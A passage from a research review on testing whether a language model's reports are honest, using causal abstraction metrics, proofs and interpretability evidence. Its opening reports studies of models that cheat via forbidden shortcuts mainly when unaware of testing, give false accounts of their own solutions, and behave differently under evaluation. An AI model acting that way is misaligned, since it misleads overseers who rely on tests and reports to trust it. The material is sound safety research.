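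*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) addresses that second question. The post distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not one believes it is a test. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the internal readings connected a belief about being tested to a concrete choice. The judge gave 43% of transcripts a score of 6 or more out of 10, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect, and the post recommends that it report both.

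Other tests provide some evidence, but it is mixed. The LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

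On a wider set of tasks, peralice also observed that Fable 5.2 gave a false account of its own solution in some runs, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. A grader had flagged these runs, but they looked innocent, and peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. The false claims were plausible enough to get past a reader who skimmed them.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The tasks were long, and in each the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its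 performance, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions.

The two results may be compatible, because peralice's added line also said what the benchmark measures. If so, a developer should worry less about whether a model infers that it is being tested than about what purpose it infers for the test. Either way, a score from recognisable tests can be too high or too low, and running more of the same tests won't correct the error.

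A developer can add a variable T to the high-level model for whether the network takes the situation to be a test. The honesty model treats T as one more kind of pressure and predicts that swapping its value leaves the report unchanged. The swap needs source runs in which T is "not a test". If the network takes every prompt a developer writes to be a test, those runs have to come from recordings of real use.

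A network's activations depend only on the text it processes, so replaying a recorded session produces essentially the same activations as the original session and gives the network no sign that it is in an experiment. The developer may still reveal the test by adding an artificial question at the end, such as "Did you delete the file?" The swap itself may also reveal it, since some models can detect that someone has disturbed their activations.

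### Checking the metrics where the answer is known

Nobody has a complete and correct explanation of a language model to check a metric such as IIA against. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses simulations whose high-level explanations are uncontroversial. One simulates the particles of a gas, and its explanation is the gas laws. Another simulates a 1970s processor, the MOS 6502, transistor by transistor, and its explanation is a network of logic gates. The ten systems also include a small transformer with weights compiled from a known program. For each system, the researchers built the translation between levels by hand and then made broken versions of the explanation.

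Of more than thirty metrics tested, those based on causal abstraction did best overall. Agreement between outputs, statistical similarity and the ability to decode a variable from the system's state did not reliably separate valid explanations from broken ones.

In six smaller but harder experiments, the broken explanation either matched the valid one in every observation or went wrong only under particular interventions. IIA detected the fault in two of them. Méloux and colleagues give two general reasons for caution about IIA. It checks only the output variables, so intermediate variables can violate the abstraction unnoticed, and it doesn't test whether the parts the explanation leaves out really have no effect.

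Their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. In its top-down version, a researcher estimates it as follows:

1. Choose one or more high-level variables at random and give them random values.
2. Choose at random a low-level state that translates to those values, and impose it.
3. In some of the trials, also disturb the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out. The high-level model predicts that this changes nothing.
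4. Run both models, translate the low-level result and record the distance between the two. Average over many trials.

Without step 3, the metric missed two of the six faults.

Step 3 addresses a weakness of swaps that matters a lot for honesty. Suppose the abstraction omits a variable S that makes the network lie when S is 1. Swaps can't reveal S unless some tested input sets it to 1. An experimenter who overwrites the ignored variables might set S to 1 by accident and see the report change.

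Testing an explanation by disturbing the variables it leaves out would be much harder in a language model than in a circuit with a dozen wires. The honesty model leaves out nearly everything in the network, including whatever the network needs to process the question and form a sentence. Random noise in all those activations would ruin the answer for reasons unrelated to honesty, while noise in only a few of them may never produce the pattern that activates S. If the report does change, the experimenter has to find out whether any real input could produce the disturbed state. Méloux and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in one of their six experiments, where disturbing the left-out variables also raised the measured error of the valid explanation and made the broken one harder to pick out.

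For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a broken explanation from a valid one. That sounds far more encouraging than a requirement of 1.5 million pairs, but the number was low because the planted faults were common. The researchers showed this with compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The broken explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which has a 1 in ℓ chance of happening in a list of ℓ different numbers. They calculated that detecting the broken explanation with 95% reliability should take about 2.5ℓ interventions, or about 38 for a list of 15, and the measured requirement followed this trend closely.

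They conclude that detecting an error on a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions, whatever the depth or width of the network. Common errors can therefore be found with few interventions even in large networks. An error on one input in a million would take on the order of a million interventions, and only if the test distribution includes that input.

The study is stronger evidence against IIA than for CAE. IIA missed faults in small systems with known answers, so it will probably miss them in larger ones too. CAE passed, but the tests were all simulations with hand-built translations, and the only transformers among them had compiled rather than trained weights.

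### Different models for different inputs

An IIA of 70% could mean that the high-level model describes the network correctly on most inputs and fails on the rest, or that it describes the network poorly on all inputs and often predicts the right output by luck. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) try to distinguish these possibilities by identifying the inputs on which each high-level model describes the network.

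*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used an earlier method to look for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction holds without exception. It took 1,000 examples from a language task, linked two of them if the swap succeeded in both directions, and searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because one failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same group. They allow a stated share of failures and divide the inputs among several high-level models.

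Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The network stored the three numbers separately in the first few layers, and only their total by the last layer. For the layers in between, the best candidate was a causal model that adds X and Y first, but no model with real intermediate steps fitted all the inputs. What the researchers call the trivial model, which has a single intermediate variable for the finished total, fits every layer perfectly because it doesn't specify how the network computes the total.

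To build a combination, they computed the results of swaps between every pair of the 1,000 inputs and chose a minimum IIA, such as 95%. For each candidate model, the algorithm starts with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often and adds others, stopping before the average drops below the minimum. It assigns the largest group to its model, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial model. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

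When the minimum was between 90% and 100%, combinations of models covered more inputs than single models did. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions as inputs, single models covered at most half without any failed swaps, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the minimum was 80%, each single model covered all 64. Several different accounts of the computation therefore pass at 80%, which suggests that a minimum this low does little to show which one is right.

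A combined model could make an honesty claim much more informative than an IIA of 93%, even when the result is bad news. For example, a developer might find that the network's report follows its belief (R = B) on questions about the code, but follows what the evaluator would judge correct (R = E) on questions about the network's own mistakes.

The groups are hard to describe. The algorithm produces a list of inputs, which is complete when there are only 64 or 1,000 possible inputs. A language model constantly receives new inputs, so the developer needs a rule that assigns a new question to a group, and has to test the rule on questions that weren't used to find it. The scores also cover only swaps within a group, not copying a state from one group into the other. An honesty claim with a strength of 88% still leaves 12% of inputs unexplained, and these could include all the ones that matter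 most.

### Proof instead of samples

A proof can replace sampling. If there are few enough cases, the proof can check each one. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, so a useful proof for a language model has to cover many inputs at once.

The equality network is small enough to show how this works. Its output is y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), where p is the difference between the first two inputs and q is the difference between the last two. On (1,1,1,0) it should answer "different", which means y must be positive. If each input can be off by up to e, as a sensor reading might be, then p is at most 2e and q is at least 1 − 2e. Since y falls as p rises or q falls, its smallest value is 0.01 − 4e. So if e is below 0.0025, the network gives the right answer for all of the infinitely many inputs in this region.

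If e is 0.00252, the proof fails because the claim is false. At one corner of the region, the output is 0 and the answer is "same". But if the errors are spread evenly, only about one input in 80,000 gives the wrong answer, so a test with 1,000 random inputs would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

Verification programs automate such proofs. The simplest ones pass a range of values through the network layer by layer, which is fast but discards how the values are related. In the equality network, h1 and h2 can't both be positive, but the program records only that each lies between 0 and 2e, so it allows their sum to reach 4e. After similar losses in the next layer and at the output, it can guarantee the answer only when e is below about 0.0008, a third of the true limit. In a language model with dozens of layers, the ranges can quickly become too wide to prove anything. More precise programs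 split the problem into cases according to which units are active, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

In 2024, Gross and others used an understanding of a network's mechanism to shorten proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. They worked with small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. The longest kind of proof involves running the network on every possible list, which gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses knowledge of the mechanism to cover many lists at once, but usually gives a weaker guarantee. Gross and others found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds, so the length and strength of a proof in effect measure how good the explanation is.

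A problem they called compounding structureless errors held them back. An explanation of a trained network always leaves a remainder in the weights that looks like noise. If this noise mostly cancels out, it hardly affects the result of a sampled test. But a proof has to use the worst case for each piece of noise unless someone can show that the pieces cancel, and these worst cases build up through the computation. Larger networks have more noise and more steps in which it can build up.

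More recent work applies verification programs to circuits, which are small subsets of a network's components that account for some behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that search for circuits with three kinds of guarantee. The first is that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. The second is that this agreement holds when activations are patched with any values in a continuous range. The third is minimality, which in its simplest form means that the circuit has no unnecessary components. On several vision models, the resulting circuits had substantially stronger guarantees than circuits from standard methods.

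The first guarantee suits images well. Changing every pixel slightly usually gives another picture of the same thing, so a small region around an image contains many inputs that a camera could produce. The guarantee suits text less well, because a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, and a small region around the numbers for one prompt usually contains no other prompt. A guarantee for that region wouldn't even cover the same question in different words.

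The guarantee about patching is closer to what an honesty claim needs. If a developer could prove that the report follows B for every value of the ignored activations within some range, no hidden variable could override the report while its activations stayed in that range. This would do by proof what the CAE attempts with random noise. But the range would have to include the values the hidden variable takes when it is active, and the developer doesn't know those values. A range wide enough to be sure of including them probably also includes values that stop the network from processing the question correctly. The report would then not follow B throughout the range, so no proof would be possible.

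A circuit guarantee also compares the network with a part of itself. It can establish that a few components produce the report, but not whether a state in that circuit is the network's best guess or its prediction of what an evaluator would say. To prove an honesty claim, the developer would need mathematical descriptions of B and of the inputs the claim covers. "Every image within this distance of that one" describes a set of inputs mathematically, but there is no obvious equivalent for "every session in which the model has destroyed something the user wanted to keep".

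## Several models and several locations can fit the same network

Even if a high-level model predicts every swap correctly, a different model might do equally well, or the same model might also fit a different part of the network. The important question for a claim about honesty is whether these competing accounts agree about untested situations.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

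Before the work on simulated systems, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, A and B. The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

They tried both strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In "where-then-what", researchers first look for a circuit that still gives the right answers after they delete the rest of the network, then look for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matches each neuron's activations. In "what-then-where", researchers start with a formula, such as "A or B, but not both", and use interchange interventions to find neurons that play the role of each intermediate step. Both strategies matched variables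 directly to neurons or groups of neurons, without learned rotations or the unrestricted maps that can make almost any claim come out true.

Where-then-what found 85 perfect circuits in this one network, and each circuit had an average of 535.8 possible gate assignments. For what-then-where, the researchers tried two formulas by hand. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, at a total of 159 different sets of locations. Together the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations.

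As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one set of locations that fitted, and none had only one gate assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models also use the same weights for many tasks, so they may have fewer competing explanations than their size suggests. They are far too large for anyone to count those explanations.

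These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every formula that fits. Of 56 candidates, four pass every swap, at 12 sets of locations. Two of the four are the same algorithm with a variable renamed, using "not both" in one and "both" in the other. The other two only add a redundant second check that at least one input is 1. The locations differ more substantially. The step "A or B" fits either of two neurons, and swapping either one alone changes the answer as the formula predicts.

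Some gate assignments differ only in states that no input produces. In one circuit, a neuron receives "not both" and "neither" from the layer below. One assignment treats it as computing "not both" or "neither", and another treats it as copying "not both". If neither input is 1, then not both are 1, so the two assignments agree on every input. They disagree only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which an experimenter can bring about by swapping one of the two values.

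### Two decompositions that pass every swap

More clearly different algorithms can also fit the same network. Consider a hand-built XOR network with these units:

- First hidden layer: u = max(0, A − B), v = max(0, B − A), w = max(0, A + B − 1).
- Second hidden layer: p = u + v + w, q = w.
- Output: y = max(0, p − q), where any positive value counts as the answer 1.

| A, B | u | v | w | p | q | y |
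|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One high-level model has the variables "only A" and "only B", which map to u and v, and outputs 1 if either is true. The other has the variables "at least one" and "both", which map to p and q, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false.

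If the base is (1,1) and the source is (1,0), copying u makes "only A" true, so the first model predicts 1. In the network, u and w are then both 1, which gives p = 2, q = 1 and y = 1, as predicted. Copying q instead makes "both" false, so the second model also predicts 1, and the network gives y = 1 − 0 = 1.

All the other swaps work too. After a swap of u or v, w adds the same amount to p and q, so y is u + v and is positive exactly when at least one of u and v is positive. After a swap of p or q, p and q are both still 0 or 1, and y is positive only when p is 1 and q is 0.

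These two explanations are consistent with each other. A finer model with all five hidden variables contains both, and each describes a stage of the computation that the other leaves out. Méloux and colleagues would still call them incompatible, because the two give different algorithms in different places for the same behaviour.

### Harmless plurality and rival models

Having several explanations is harmless if they make the same predictions for every input and intervention the claim covers. This can be true of a coarse description and a fine one, or of two descriptions that use different names for the same variable. Explanations are rivals if they fit all the evidence so far but make different predictions about other cases the claim covers.

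Finding several circuits for the same task in real language models can be harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so that A B C D … A B C continues with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which might suggest that the models use different mechanisms for them.

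However, the connections specific to one group of tokens also worked for the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common tokens confirmed that the internal states were interchangeable. The researchers also trained small networks that used different components for two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The search procedure therefore seems to select one of many equivalent circuits. The tests could still have missed accuracy differences of a percentage point or two, or differences at particular token positions.

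When several locations fit the same network, this can cause trouble for monitoring even if it is harmless for an explanation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions in three small language models. One question leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is Simba, which usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

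When all 12 neurons together changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change it alone. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz identified these pairs from the scores of the two candidate answers and did not check what text the models would write. If a report about a deleted file works similarly, a developer who monitors one set of neurons may miss another set that can change the report by itself.

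Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, built a clear example of rival models. Each image contains three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters: the left one if the first is below 5, and the right one otherwise. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, higher digits are reddish and lower ones greenish, so a network can solve the task using either shape or colour.

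Networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use the colours. Both explanations, that the networks use shapes and that they use colours, fit every ordinary image equally well, so collecting more of those images would never show which is right.

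A causal model in which the network reports its own belief and one in which it reports what its evaluator would judge correct are also rivals, because they differ where the evaluator is wrong. An honesty claim can still hold when many harmless alternatives fit the network, but a single rival of this kind undermines it.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues respond pragmatically to their own findings, suggesting that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it serves a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network's behaviour. They interpret part of the dispute about distributed alignment search (DAS) in the same way. The developers of DAS could defend a direction it finds as useful for prediction and control, even if that direction explained little about the network's ordinary mechanism.

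This is a reasonable standard for someone fixing a fault, who can try the repair and see whether it works. But a safety case has to support predictions about questions whose answers nobody can check. Success on checkable questions is evidence about the uncheckable ones only if it rules out the rival accounts of the network.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, raise a similar objection to purely pragmatic interpretability. They argue that success on a substitute task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the substitute but fail on the real target. A developer can still choose between equivalent explanations on pragmatic grounds, but needs evidence against the others.

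An audit also needs different auditors to reach compatible conclusions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. He used a standard software library to find circuits in GPT-2 Small for the task of naming who received something. Of 15,840 combinations of previously published settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread.

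Two randomly chosen analysts would have made different statements 73.2% of the time. They would most often have attributed the behaviour to early layers, and next most often to late layers. Some of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27% of pairs still disagreed when the circuits were the same size and the statements mentioned only the layers. Random circuits would have led to different statements 38% of the time on that test, so the method finds some real structure.

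Unlike the Pythia circuits, these circuits also behaved differently from one another, with agreement barely above chance. Mahale varied the method as well as the tokens, and about a third of the circuits contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, so some may have captured too little of the behaviour to be comparable. The study covers one model and one task, and it examined circuits rather than testing a stated high-level model. A developer making an honesty claim should fix the high-level model, the sites and the scoring in advance, or report how the conclusion changes under other defensible choices.

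### What the evidence can settle

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which equivalence class a method can identify, meaning a set of explanations we can't tell apart with the available evidence. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised. The filings are in the same class if we can only look at them or weigh them, but we can tell them apart with a magnet.

Three levels of evidence support different kinds of claims. Observing activations supports a claim about correlation. Intervening supports a claim about the effect of changing a state, for the cases tested. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case if the state had been different. An experimenter can often test such a claim for a recorded session by rerunning it with the state changed, but the result doesn't automatically apply to other sessions.

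One of their examples is a vector that reliably makes a model more polite or more likely to refuse requests when added to its activations. This shows that the vector can control the behaviour, but not that the model has an internal variable for the concept, because the vector may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers still often conclude from such results that the model has a variable for refusal or represents honesty. Better evidence would include transfer to new situations and a causal abstraction in which the intervention combines correctly with others. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported.

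How large a class is acceptable depends on the purpose. For an honesty claim, the class can include networks that differ only in how they number the coordinates that store their belief, B, but not both a network that reports B and one that reports the evaluator's judgement, E.

Suppose each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves that a re-encoding is guaranteed to preserve every constructive abstraction built on these blocks if and only if it re-encodes each block separately, without losing information, with or without moving the coordinates around afterward. The researcher has to update the record of which block belongs to which variable.

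The guarantee doesn't extend to re-encodings that mix blocks. Suppose a network stores B and E in two separate places, each as 0 or 1. The coordinates "B differs from E" and E describe the same states without losing information, but B no longer has its own place. To set B to 0, an experimenter would have to copy the current value of E into the first coordinate instead of writing a fixed value. The theorem assumes that the right blocks and the right high-level model are already known, so it doesn't show whether a block holds B or E.

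In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from the detailed system instead of asking an expert to propose it. They prove they can recover its variables, up to simple relabelling, if each one has "anchors", meaning some detailed variables that influence only that variable and some that are influenced only by it. A developer would still have to work out what the recovered variables mean, and nobody knows whether a language model's belief about a deleted file has anchors.

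### Certifying that the surviving models agree

Khanzadeh and colleagues' method doesn't require a unique explanation, only that the remaining ones agree. It starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the ordinary data, then repeats three steps:

1. Find a permitted intervention on which at least two candidates disagree.
2. Perform it on the network.
3. Discard every candidate that made the wrong prediction.

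The method stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention. If the network's real structure was among the original candidates, those predictions are correct, even for interventions that nobody performed. For continuous quantities, they are guaranteed only to within a chosen error.

On the coloured digits, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, about an eighth as many as random probing with the same stopping rule. The researchers checked the certificates against every permitted intervention. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the candidates included the network's real structure.

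The researchers also tested what happens when the real structure is missing from the candidates. Every candidate assumed that one unit carried the network's reading of the first digit. In three networks, the researchers built a separate route for that reading, so that changing the unit had no effect. When the permitted interventions included setting this unit, 97% of runs over the widest range of interventions ended with an incorrect certificate. This happened because the method tests only points on which the candidates disagree, and they all agreed that the unit mattered. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the incorrect certificates.

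An ungrounded report could pass in the same way. If the report depends on the state at the chosen site in every model on a developer's list, nothing in the method would lead the developer to test that dependence. The list should therefore include models in which the report does not depend on that state, and the developer should perform some interventions at random even after the listed models agree. The method would also be harder to apply to a language model, because someone would first have to find the variables among thousands of activations.

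### Networks trained to contain a known algorithm

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the high-level model before they train the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training. The researcher assigns a part of the network to each high-level variable, performs swaps during training, and penalises any difference between the network's output and the high-level model's prediction. Interchange intervention training changes the network itself, whereas DAS minimises a similar loss by adjusting only the alignment map.

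If the loss reaches zero on every possible swap, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to data from people with type 1 diabetes and notes that assigning the variables to different parts of the network can change the results.

Swapping only the assigned parts can miss other parts of the network that affect the output. Suppose the high-level model computes 3x + 2 from an intermediate variable equal to x. The network has a unit h = x assigned to that variable and two other units, m = x and n = −x. Its output is 3h + 2 + m + n. On every input m and n cancel, and swapping h gives the predicted result, so the loss is zero. But copying m alone from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output by 4, although nothing in the high-level model corresponds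 to m.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, closed this loophole with stricter training that also swaps the parts with no assigned variable and penalises any resulting change in the output. They used it to make 86 small transformers with known circuits. They trained the 16 main ones until swapping either assigned or unassigned parts gave the intended output every time on validation data. In networks trained without the stricter penalty, some components outside the intended circuit had large effects.

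Researchers can use such networks to check whether a search method finds an answer they already know. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits. The method that removes connections one by one according to their measured effect clearly outperformed one that learns which components to keep. A fast approximation based on gradients did poorly in its basic form but well in an improved one. A good score shows that a method can find a planted circuit, but other models may also fit a network that was trained to fit one. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

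Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the stricter training to test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. Their networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They trained 100 networks for each of six known algorithms. Their test makes variants of a network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether a variant's internal states resemble the original's more than another network's. If the variant resembles both about equally, the two networks probably use the same algorithm.

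The score is 1 when two networks cannot be told apart by their states and 0 when they always can. It was high between networks that use the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks that use different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between networks that sort the list and networks that count its members. On the task of naming who received something, the score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that they use different circuits. A developer with a reference network known to report its own belief might use such a test to check another model for the same structure, but nobody has such a reference for a large language model.

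### Training an honest-report structure

A developer could try to build the reference by assigning a site to B and training the network until swaps of B and of pressure have the effects that the honesty model predicts. The high-level model could also include an action, such as whether the coding model tries to restore the file, so that the same swap has to change both what the model reports and what it does. If this worked, the report would be grounded by design, at least on the training distribution.

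Choosing the training targets is harder. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) observes that interchange intervention training relies on a structure the researcher supplies. The developer has to write a rule that computes the right value of B for each source run. For a deleted file, the rule might use the command log, but the developer has no target for a question they can't answer.

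Even correct targets don't determine what the site will hold. The training can control where the deciding state is and what it affects, but Friedl and colleagues' problem remains. If the developer is right about every training example, a state that predicts the developer's conclusion would satisfy the training equally well. Hiding evidence from a simulated evaluator would again help only against that evaluator's mistakes.

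The stricter penalty also covers only the inputs used in training. Gupta and colleagues note that it makes the unassigned parts have a constant effect across the task's inputs, but not necessarily across others. A hidden variable that stays inactive throughout training would add nothing to the penalty but could still change the report later.

Applying the penalty to a language model would also require care. Most of the model's unassigned activations carry the question and the wording of the answer, so swapping them between unrelated conversations should change the output. The developer could instead swap them only between runs that share a question and evidence but differ in who is asking or how angry they are. This would penalise a network if those differences changed its output, but it would miss any influence the developer hadn't thought to vary.

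## How freedom in the alignment map can make any claim true

Both explanations of the hand-built XOR network fit because the network had states for their variables. A flexible alignment map can make a high-level model fit even a network that has no such states. The map does some computation before and after each swap, so a complicated enough map can compute the answer itself, and the researcher will wrongly attribute that computation to the network.

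Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if nothing restricts the alignment map, then under mild conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. An algorithm here is any high-level causal model that gives the right answer for every input.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has five assumptions:

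- Someone could number the possible inputs one by one, as is true of all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, there are some activations from which the remaining layers would give that answer.
- The network is big enough. Each variable of the algorithm can have a neuron of its own, in the right order of computation, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
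- The network answers every input correctly.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose a network reads numbered command logs and answers whether a coding model deleted a file. Each log produces different activations at some layer, so the map can translate the activations for log 17 into the coordinates (17, 17), those for log 42 into (42, 42), and so on. The first coordinate stands for the belief B. It determines B because a log's number is enough to look up whether that log shows a deletion.

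Suppose log 17 shows a deletion and log 42 doesn't. Copying the first coordinate from the run on log 17 into the run on log 42 gives (17, 42). In ordinary runs the two coordinates are always equal, so the researcher can choose which activations this new pair translates back into. The honest model, R = B, predicts "yes", so the researcher picks activations that make the remaining layers output "yes". Once the researcher has done the same for every other pair, all swaps succeed. The spare second coordinate records which run is the base, in case the prediction also depends on something else in that run.

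The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer and also covers swaps from runs that earlier swaps have altered. It needs a separate set of activations for every pair, which is always possible with real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. But a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has up to 2^65,536 possible values, far more than any test could use.

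The other assumptions are also realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct if it has random weights. The third assumption would fail if a model could never output some tokens, but this seems to be rare in practice.

### What remains of an honesty claim

In the honest model, the report R equals B, while in its rival R follows the evaluator's judgement E. If both models include B and E, the two variables agree on every input, and the network's answers match them, then by the theorem there is one map under which copying B changes the report exactly as the honest model predicts, and another under which copying B has no effect, as the rival predicts. A developer could therefore appear to establish either conclusion about the same network by choosing the right map.

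Even claims about irrelevant variables can pass the test. Let Z record whether a log has an even number of lines, and let the report be correct unless someone has forced Z to the wrong value. Z is always right on ordinary inputs, so this model gives the right answer on all of them and counts as an algorithm for the task. The theorem therefore guarantees a map that locates Z in the network and under which the report depends on Z.

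Under these conditions, only a wrong answer to an ordinary input can rule out an algorithm. The claim that the network represents X and reports it therefore adds nothing to the claim that its reports are right, which a developer could check without looking inside the network. Including an action in the high-level model doesn't help if the network can produce every combination of report and action, because the researcher can then choose activations that lead to both the predicted report and the predicted action.

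### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried. They compared three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so a swap replaces individual neurons.
- The linear map rotates the activation space, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).
- The non-linear map is itself a small neural network that can run backwards. Each of its layers adds to one half of the vector something computed from the other half, which a researcher can undo by subtracting it again.

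They first used the equality task, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. Their networks had three hidden layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of the questions correctly. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the comparisons dropped sharply in the third layer, much as in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. A flexible enough map therefore removes the drop that had seemed to show where the network finishes using the comparisons.

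On networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is about 50%. This is probably because an untrained network scrambles its inputs but keeps the information in them, so a map can learn to compare the objects itself and then write activations that produce the right answer.

The same thing happened with language models. Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect for the untrained version of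 every model and worse for the trained versions of the two smallest.

The theorem doesn't cover a network that fails the task, because its ordinary answers already differ from the algorithm's. IIA doesn't detect this because it scores answers after a swap. Pairing an input with itself would reveal the ordinary answer, but random pairs almost never do this. A developer can easily catch such a network by also checking its ordinary answers, but that check won't detect a model that answers correctly for the wrong reasons.

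One algorithm for the equality task, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% IIA with every kind of map. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the hidden states still contained the information. Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same hidden state. But some states in the trained networks were very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between any two states was 0.0003, while the smallest between states that differed in one of the comparisons was 0.015, about 45 times as large. The map apparently lacked the capacity to separate such close states. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% IIA on those examples, but with the full training set it never got above 55%, even on the training data.

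### Whether a rock computes

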